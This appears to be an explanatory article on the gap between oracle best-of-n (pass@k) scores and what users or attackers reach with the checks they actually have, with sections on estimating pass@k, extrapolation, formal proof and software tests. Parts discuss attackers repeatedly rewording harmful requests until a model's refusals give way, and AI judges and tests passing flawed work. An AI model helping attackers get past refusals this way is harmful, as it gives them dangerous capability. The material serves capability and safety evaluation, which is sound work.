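# The verifier gap: oracle best-of-n scores and the performance people can reach in practice

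## What a best-of-n score measures and what it assumes

In a best-of-n evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model the same task n times and counts a success if any attempt is right. Researchers use this method on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to work through a task over many steps. A model's best-of-n score is often well above its score on a single try.

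The evaluator can compute that score because the evaluator has an answer key or an automatic test. A person who brings a real problem to the model usually has neither, and must find the right answer, if there is one, among n attempts that may be mostly wrong. How well they can do this determines how close their results come to the best-of-n score.

### Why a model answers differently on each attempt

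A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Because each token depends on all the tokens before it, two runs that differ early can produce quite different outputs.

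In practice, repeated runs at temperature zero differ, even though the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size varies with load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

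Agent results also vary because tools and timing differ from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. Runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The share of problems solved in one pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

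An attempt, or sample, is one complete, independent try at a task. For an agent, this means the whole run, from reading the task to submitting a result. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) counts attempts this way. Pass@1 is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave pass@k its present form. It describes pass@k as taking the best of k samples, "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" (unit tests are small programs that check whether code does its job). It adds that a programmer using the model for autocomplete has no such tests and wants one suggestion rather than a hundred. Oracle best-of-n is the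 score a model would get if such an oracle chose from its n attempts and always found a correct one when there was one. On pass-or-fail tasks, it equals pass@n.

When quality is measured on a scale, the oracle picks the best attempt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle gets 0.90. If a judge rates all four equally, the user has to choose at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

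The same model can look much stronger or weaker depending on the measure. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With five attempts per problem, at least one attempt succeeded on 52.9% of problems, and all five succeeded on 15.5%.

### One task and many attempts

For a single task the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 - p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt is right, so

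P(at least one correct attempt among n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 2%), ten attempts will include a correct one 18.3% of the time. A hundred attempts will include one 86.7% of the time, since 0.98^100 is about 0.133, and two hundred will include one 98.2% of the time. The oracle score at two hundred attempts is therefore close to 100%, even though the model still fails 98% of single attempts.

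Sampling more attempts does not make each one more likely to be correct. A pool of 100 contains two correct attempts on average, so someone who picks one at random is right 2% of the time, the same as if they had asked once. Knowing for certain that the pool contains a correct attempt raises their chance only to 2.3% (0.02 divided by 0.867, the probability that a pool contains at least one). About 31% of the pools with a correct attempt have only one.

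If the model cannot produce a correct answer to a task, p is zero and more attempts do not help. Because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, an evaluator cannot calculate its pass@n by putting the average p into the formula, and has to measure it with repeated attempts at each task. The formula gives only the probability that a correct attempt exists, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. The paper uses a separate formula for success with a checker that makes mistakes.

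### Producing a correct attempt and recognising it

A user benefits from repeated attempts only if the model produces a correct attempt and somebody or something recognises it. Brown and colleagues call the first condition coverage and the second precision. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls the second identifiability.

A verifier, or check, is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a laboratory experiment or an expert who reads the result. A selector is any procedure that picks one attempt from the pool, with or without a verifier. Picking at random counts as a selector, though a poor one. The verifier gap is the oracle best-of-n score minus the score a person reaches with the selector they have.

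No selector can beat the oracle on the same pool of attempts, because it can only return an attempt that is already in the pool. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states this formally and points out that the bound holds even when the attempts are not independent. It also notes that the oracle score exists only after grading. A selector working on a live problem therefore has no access to it.

Generating more attempts does not by itself make it easier to recognize a correct one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a family of artificial tasks. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers, and nothing in the problem reveals which one is right. The model proposes each of them half the time. Ten attempts contain the right answer 99.9% of the time, so the oracle score is close to perfect. A selector with no further information is right only half the time, however many attempts there are.

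Real tasks usually offer some clue to which attempt is correct, but how good the clue is varies by field. In formal mathematics, a computer checks each line of a proof, so recognizing a correct one takes almost no effort and nearly all of the coverage turns into solved problems. Word problems with a numerical answer have no such checker. On one set of these, Brown and colleagues found that a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised its coverage from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried practical ways of selecting an answer, by voting or by scoring the answers with a second model. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so almost none of the added coverage turned into solved problems.

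Sunkaraneni and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the attempts fixed and changing only the information available to the selector. They had a model choose from one pool of proposed software fixes, with an oracle score of 79.2%, by comparing pairs. When that model could also consult the project's code, the share of problems solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, which narrowed the verifier gap from 12.2 to 9.6 percentage points. The gap therefore depends on who or what is choosing and the information they have, as well as on the model that generated the attempts.

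### How much of the gain a selector recovers

The verifier gap is in percentage points, which makes it awkward to compare across tasks. A gap of ten points is small if repeated attempts added fifty and large if they added twelve. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore use oracle-gap recovery, the share of the possible gain that a selector obtains:

oracle-gap recovery = (selector score - pass@1) / (oracle score - pass@1)

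Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks on one attempt, 60% when an oracle chooses among its attempts, and 35% when a real selector chooses. The oracle gains 40 points over a single attempt and the selector gains 15, so recovery is 15/40, or 37.5%. The verifier gap is the remaining 25 points.

Two measured cases show how widely recovery can vary. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, and chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified. To choose among them, they used model calls to reject flawed fixes and then compare the rest in pairs.

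| Case | Pass@1 | With selector | Oracle | Verifier gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 37.5% |
| Codex-S, 100 attempts (Chen and colleagues) | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 33 points | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, 8 attempts (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 2.6 points | 78.3% |

These cases differ in model, tasks and number of attempts, so the table doesn't rank the selectors. The ratio is also less reliable when the possible gain is small. The 67.0% for GPT-5.4 nano comes from a single run per problem, so it would vary if the test were repeated. If it had been two points higher or lower, recovery would have been about 74% or 81%. When the oracle score equals pass@1, there is no gain to recover and the ratio is undefined. The ratio is negative when a selector prefers wrong answers and so does worse than a random draw.

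### Why safety evaluators want the maximum

For an ordinary product, it makes sense to report average performance. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, want to know before a developer releases a model the worst that somebody could do with it. A determined attacker will retry, reword the request and add tools. If an evaluator sees one attempt fail and reports that the model cannot do the task, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs.

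OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need extra safeguards, aims its tests at "the full extent of model capabilities". The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the UK government, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for evaluation at the upper limit of a model's abilities. Bringing out that best performance is called elicitation. AISI's list of techniques includes better prompts, access to tools, and generating several responses and choosing the best one.

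That last technique differs from the others because it can depend on the evaluator's answer key. An attacker can copy a good prompt or install the same tools, but cannot copy the key. If the evaluator uses the key to choose among the model's answers, the score combines what the model can produce with what the evaluator knows.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Novices are also the people least likely to tell a sound protocol from a plausible wrong one. In the invented example above, a novice who cannot judge the attempts scores 20%, while a specialist with a good test may score close to 60%. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their expertise at assessing outputs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*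 (2026) argues that evaluators should match their elicitation effort to the technical skill of the attacker they have in mind, and write the match down in advance. Evaluators ought to treat the attacker's means of checking outputs the same way.

There is still a good case for reporting the oracle score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a potential, distinct from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent and the setting in which the model runs. An oracle score is a legitimate measure of that potential, and may even underestimate it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because tools and techniques keep improving. The oracle score is an upper limit only for someone choosing from the same pool of attempts, so it does not limit an attacker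 who makes more attempts or repairs a failed one. The same score can therefore overstate what a novice would get from a hundred attempts today and understate what a skilled team would get next year.

To estimate what a particular person could achieve, an evaluator first measures how often at least one of n attempts succeeds, where n is the number of attempts that person could make. The evaluator then finds out how the person can check those attempts. If the check sometimes errs, the evaluator estimates how often the person would succeed by resampling until the check accepts an attempt. If the person has no check, they can use a majority vote, a reward model (a second model trained to score outputs) or the model's judgement of its own attempts, and the evaluator can measure how much of the best-of-n score each method recovers. Developers can also train a model to succeed on the first attempt,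 which narrows the gap between the best-of-n score and practical performance without any check. The number of attempts and the available checks differ greatly between cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, so the evaluator needs to know both before deciding which score belongs in a safety assessment.

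## Measuring how often at least one attempt succeeds

An evaluator who runs a task exactly k times learns only whether at least one attempt succeeded, and a second batch of k attempts could easily give the opposite result. Chen and colleagues got a steadier estimate by drawing more than k attempts and using all of them. For Codex, they drew 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100.

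### Estimating pass@k from a pool of attempts

Let N be the number of attempts the evaluator draws at a task, c the number of those that are correct, and k the number of attempts the user or attacker could make. The estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 - C(N - c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of N, and C(N - c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches with no correct attempt. The evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results.

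Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task, 2 are correct, and the user can run 5 attempts. There are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts from the 10, and 56 ways to pick 5 from the 8 wrong ones. The estimated chance that at least one of the user's 5 attempts succeeds is 1 - 56/252, or 77.8%.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts underestimates pass@k on average. With the observed rate of 20%, the formula gives 1 - 0.8^5, or 67.2%. The bias arises because the observed rate is sometimes above the true p and sometimes below it, and an underestimate raises the calculated chance that every attempt fails by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

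With large pools, the numbers in the exact formula become unwieldy. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid such numbers by multiplying the terms (1 - k/i) for every i from N - c + 1 to N, which gives the same fraction. In the example, the product is (1 - 5/9) × (1 - 5/10), or 22.2%.

The number of attempts, N, should be well above k, because the estimate is noisiest when N equals k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive the variance in that case as (1 - p)^N - (1 - p)^(2N) in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. For a task with p = 2% and 100 attempts, the standard error is 34 percentage points for pass@100 and 1.4 for pass@1. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times k attempts, and puts the worst-case 95% margin of error at 1.4 to 2.0 points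 on MBPP, a set of 974 short programming problems. On a benchmark of 30 tasks with N equal to k, the worst case would be about 18 points. The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable on small benchmarks, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) addresses this with a Bayesian method that reports the uncertainty about each success probability.

Temperature is one of two settings that can shift the whole curve. Chen and colleagues found that for a small version of Codex, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when only one attempt has to be right. An evaluator measuring the verifier gap should therefore run the oracle and the real selector on the same pool of attempts, so that the temperature is the same for both.

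The other is the token limit. If a model is still writing when it reaches the limit, the evaluator finds no final answer and marks the attempt wrong. Extra attempts don't help if the limit is too short for the answer. When Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) raised the limit on mathematics problems in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, pass@64 rose by more than fifty points.

### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

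The three invented benchmarks below have almost the same pass@1.

| Success probability per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | Pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10.0% | 65.1% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0.1% on the rest | 10.05% | 45.1% | 54.8% | 81.6% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 10.0% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On the second benchmark, a hundred attempts per task solve 55% of the tasks, whereas an evaluator who knew only the average success rate would predict that they solve nearly all of them. The second and third benchmarks have nearly the same score at ten attempts per task but differ by more than thirty percentage points at a thousand.

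Success rates vary in this way across problems in real benchmarks. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In a hundred attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the third.

The spread also determines the shape of the curve. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. At p = 20%, about three more attempts halve that chance. Averages over a benchmark improve far more slowly, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Once the model has solved the easier tasks, further gains depend on a tail of tasks with very small p. If that tail has a particular shape, the unsolved share falls as a power of k, roughly k^(-b).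 With b = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found such tails in data on 128 mathematics problems and in data on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly reworded to get past a model's refusals. One model in the second dataset, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. Every request eventually succeeded against it, and its curve climbed faster than a power law.

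### What Brown and colleagues measured in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* measured how far coverage can rise. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem on four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder word problems), MiniF2F-MATH (problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof) and CodeContests (competitive programming). They stopped at 250 attempts on a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, to save money, because the model had to repair real software over many steps.

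On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% and cost $39.

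All of these are oracle scores: the 56% counts a problem as solved if any of 250 proposed repairs passed the benchmark's own tests.

On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage kept rising between 100 and 10,000 attempts, reaching 126 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues also tested three practical ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts, for reasons discussed in the section on votes and reward models. Even for the method that improved most, the verifier gap grew from 42 points at 100 attempts to 57 at 10,000.

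### Newer models, and the tasks they never solve

Recent models start much higher, and on some benchmarks they gain almost nothing after the first few attempts. Eight attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 79.0%, but when Sunkaraneni and colleagues doubled the number to sixteen, the oracle score rose only to 79.2%, one more problem out of 500. SWE-bench Verified uses a different selection of problems from the Lite set, so the two curves are not directly comparable, but the Verified curve is clearly much flatter.

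Gains slowed similarly in mathematics, at a lower level. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check, 32 times. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that pass@N rose from 29% with one run to 39% with four, 45% with 16 and 46% with 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50%.

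A curve levels off below 100% if the model has blind spots, meaning tasks on which p is zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the oracle score converges to the share of tasks with p above zero. They also point out that a plateau in real data does not reveal that share, because the model would eventually solve some of the tasks that remain unsolved. If a model fails all N attempts at a task, p could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests failed all 10,000 attempts at every problem, so its success rate on any one problem could still be as high as about 0.03%.

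In a small test of this, Epoch AI took ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, bringing the total to 132 per problem. None succeeded, so p on each problem is probably below 2.3%. These failures are weaker evidence of inability than they may seem. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is about 0.1%, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of success.

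Which problems a model never solves also depends on its tools. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's collection that could search the web, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system in the collection had solved. Across all runs, the models together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that this share would stay below 70% no matter how many more times the same models were run.

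In 2026 a single newer model, Claude Fable 5, passed that figure with a score of 87% on the same difficulty tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The forecast concerned the models of October 2025, so this result does not refute it. The benchmark had also changed. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores across the board. Some of the "unsolvable" problems may have had wrong answer keys. Brown and colleagues found such an error in GSM8K, where the one problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed in all 10,000 attempts had an incorrect answer in the key.

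A flat curve can also result from how the evaluator ran the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models for AISI on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Dividing a fixed budget among separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a command line. On those tasks, many short attempts may show less of what a model can do than a few long ones.

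McFadyen and colleagues also let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run. In one condition, they told the model after each submission whether it was right. Submitting repeatedly improved results on every benchmark where they tested it. The model can learn from a failure and change its approach, so these submissions are not independent attempts. An evaluator therefore cannot predict their success rate from pass@1 or an ordinary pass@k curve.

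### Extending the curve beyond the attempts drawn

The pass@k estimator works only when k is no larger than N. An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than an evaluator can, so evaluators usually fit a curve to the measured part and extend it. Brown and colleagues fitted coverage = exp(a·k^b), where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. The curve matched most of their data but fit some results poorly, most noticeably on MiniF2F-MATH. The section on cyberattacks discusses a curve that OpenAI extrapolated for hacking challenges.

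Kazdan and colleagues tested how well such extensions predict. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems on three benchmarks, gave each method a small part of the data, and compared its forecast with the full record. The common method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, predicted poorly and often forecast success rates above 100%. It treats the points on the curve as independent although they all come from the same attempts, and it weights them equally although some are much noisier than others. The trend at small k may also differ from the trend at large k.

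Their own method uses the raw counts of successes and attempts to fit a beta distribution (from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the values of p across tasks, then averages 1 - (1 - p)^k over that distribution. It gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine the success rate at large k. These forecasts came closest to the true values across the models and benchmarks.

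Even so, a beta distribution puts no weight on p = 0, so a curve fitted this way always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the model can never solve some of the tasks. With only a few attempts per task, an evaluator could not use the fit to tell the second invented benchmark above from the third. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check success rates below one in 10,000, and their method assumes independent attempts. An evaluator who publishes an extrapolated figure should show where the measurements end.

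### Noise that widens the gap

The pass@k estimator is right on average for one model with one set-up. But if an evaluator tries several prompts, tools or versions of a model and keeps the best result for each task, noise biases the score upward, because the best result is often partly luck. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed, drew 16 answers per version to each of 240 geometry problems, and counted a problem as covered if a version's success rate was at least 10%. An oracle that picked the best version for each problem, rather than the best attempt as in a best-of-n score, covered 11.3 points more than the best single version. When they shuffled the right and wrong marks among the versions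 within each problem, which erased any real difference between versions, the gap still averaged 9.6 points.

The gap shrank in two further checks. When Cakiroglu and colleagues picked versions using half the answers and scored them on the other half, it fell to 2.0 points. With 64 new answers per version, it was 5.8 points, of which shuffling reproduced 4.7. These tests could have missed a small real advantage. An evaluator comparing prompts or tools can use the same half-and-half method.

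Grading errors can also inflate a best-of-n score. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same repair on different runs. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad repairs, 250 bad repairs have a 92% chance of producing at least one apparent success. The flaky tests had little effect in this case, since the results were similar without the affected problems. On CodeContests, by contrast, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, which lowers coverage.

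### Lucky guesses

On a four-option multiple-choice question, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 1 - 0.75^10, or 94%. A high pass@k on short answers may therefore measure little besides guessing.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem on a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the same model solved 14.9% on at least a fifth of its attempts and only 1.1% on at least four-fifths.

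Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 - τ)^(k-1). For k = 100, more than 99% of that weight is on values of τ below 5%, so pass@100 contains almost no information about whether a model solves a task reliably. This matters a great deal to someone who must choose among the attempts, but hardly at all to an attacker who can check each attempt perfectly and needs only one success.

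Evaluators can remove most of the guessing by choosing tasks with long or unusual answers. Epoch AI considers guessing negligible on FrontierMath, where answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. McFadyen and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When short answers are unavoidable, evaluators can report the pass@k of random guessing beside the model's.

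Another approach is to read the attempts. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and judged it valid in 96 cases. The sample included three answers to each of five problems that the model solved on at most 10% of attempts, where luck was the most likely explanation. Of these 15 answers, 11 had sound reasoning, one did not, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. Most of the rare successes were therefore real solutions that a good enough checker could have recognised. However, the sample is small and the problems are easy by current standards.

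*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a very different result. An automated score flagged flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models, and behind 59% of those from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. The two results may differ because the automated score counts flaws that a human reader would accept.

Automated judges can also err badly in the other direction, by accepting flawed reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer intact. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Two of the judges relied mostly on the final answer, and their acceptance rates fell sharply only when it was wrong. An evaluator who wants to filter out lucky guesses with an AI judge should first test it on solutions with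 planted errors, and read at least the rarest successes by hand.

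## Finding out what check the user or attacker has

After measuring how often at least one attempt succeeds, the evaluator describes the check that a particular user or attacker could use to find a successful attempt.

### Six questions about a check

The evaluator first writes down what counts as success for the person, since a check may measure something slightly different. Six questions then cover most of what matters:

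1. Who or what judges an attempt?
2. How often does the check accept a wrong attempt, and how often does it reject a correct one?
3. What does each check cost in money, materials and working time?
4. How soon does the result arrive?
5. Can the person try again after a failure, or does a failure use up materials or warn a defender?
6. Does the check judge each step of the work or only the finished result?

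Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but uses it to predict which tasks developers can train AI to solve. The list also includes whether the check can handle many attempts at once and whether it gives a graded score, which would let a person rank attempts that all fall short.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Reading code line by line is tedious, but someone with good test cases can check any number of programs quickly. The evaluator should therefore ask what check the person could build or buy, as well as what they have now.

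To measure the error rates, the evaluator can give the person a mix of right and wrong attempts, unlabeled, and count how many wrong ones they accept and how many right ones they reject. Published figures are often instead the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. That share also depends on how often the model is right, so it doesn't carry over to another model or to harder tasks.

### Formal proof, a nearly perfect check

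On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

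They could do so without first understanding the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide, dated two days after the release, still rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not fully prove.

The check was also fast. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. But very large proofs need large computers. Anthropic had earlier produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked a mathematician to examine it, but the mathematician's computer ran out of memory. The check finished on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog.

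Lean checks every proof with a small program called a kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs in 2026, which AI models had become very good at finding. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with its own proof of consistency and checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When several independently written kernels accept a proof, an error would have to get past all of them. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

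Errors are more likely in the formal statement. Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person has to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Xena reports that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

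Some statements are harder to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted the wording. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. An evaluator can treat the kernel's error rate as close to zero, but should ask who will read the statement.

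### Software tests

According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), a wrong software repair can pass its tests because the tests never run the affected code, or because they run it without checking the behaviour that matters.

How often this happens depends on the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs to short contest programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of LeetCode, a programming-practice site, rejected four of them, or 1.85%.

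Wrong repairs to large projects seem to pass more often. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 repairs that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all the available developer tests, 68 (7.8%) failed. Another 215 behaved differently from the reference repair on automatically generated tests, though that is not always an error.

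Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and that these tests may fail a fix that solves the same problem in another way.

A user's tests are often weaker than the benchmark's. SWE-bench grades a repair with the project's existing tests plus those that developers added along with the real fix. A user who finds a new bug has only the existing tests, which passed despite the bug. To measure what this user could achieve, an evaluator should let the selector see only the existing tests and keep the added ones for grading.

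### Target systems, experiments and human judgement

An attacker who tries to break into a computer system can often tell from its response whether the attempt worked. The attacker may learn this within seconds and for free, but a failed attempt can alert the defender, who may then fix the vulnerability or block the attacker.

Laboratory experiments are slower and use up materials. A positive result with good controls can be strong evidence that a procedure works, but a negative result is harder to interpret because the instructions may be wrong or the person may have carried them out badly. Someone making a weapon faces further obstacles to getting this feedback. Some claims take even longer to test. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to evaluate.

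Experts can judge work for which no test exists, and can notice faults that the tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing by including human repairs that the projects had adopted. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score, and many rejections were for basic functional errors.

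However, experts are often unsure. The PatchDiff auditors read 77 of the suspicious repairs by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. An evaluator who records only "accept" or "reject" would miss this uncertainty, so it helps to let the expert answer "don't know" and to record what they would do next.

A novice can be a good judge when success is easy to see. Wei notes that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson would probably not notice a security hole in it, though. A novice reading technical instructions can judge little more than whether they sound plausible.

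The table gives rough starting points, which an evaluator should replace with measurements for the person and task in question.

| Check | Main source of error | Cost and delay | After a failure | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal statement differs from the intended one | Seconds to hours of computing | Free to retry | Every line |
| Software tests | Faults outside the tested cases | Usually seconds to minutes | Free to retry | Usually the finished program |
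| Target system's response | Few errors once access is plain | Often seconds | May alert the defender | Often each step |
| Laboratory experiment | Poor technique or controls | Often days or longer, plus materials | Must replace materials | Stages that the person can measure |
| Expert's reading | Uncertainty, overlooked faults | Minutes to hours of skilled time | Free to retry | Steps or finished result |
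| Novice's impression | Hidden faults, plausible nonsense | Minutes | Free to retry | Mostly visible results |

### Checking every step or only the end

Suppose a task has five steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. If the person can check every step and retry it until it works, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole task takes ten.

If the check works only on the finished result, all five steps must go right in the same run. The chance of that is 0.5^5, or 1 in 32, so the person needs 32 full runs on average, which is 160 step-attempts.

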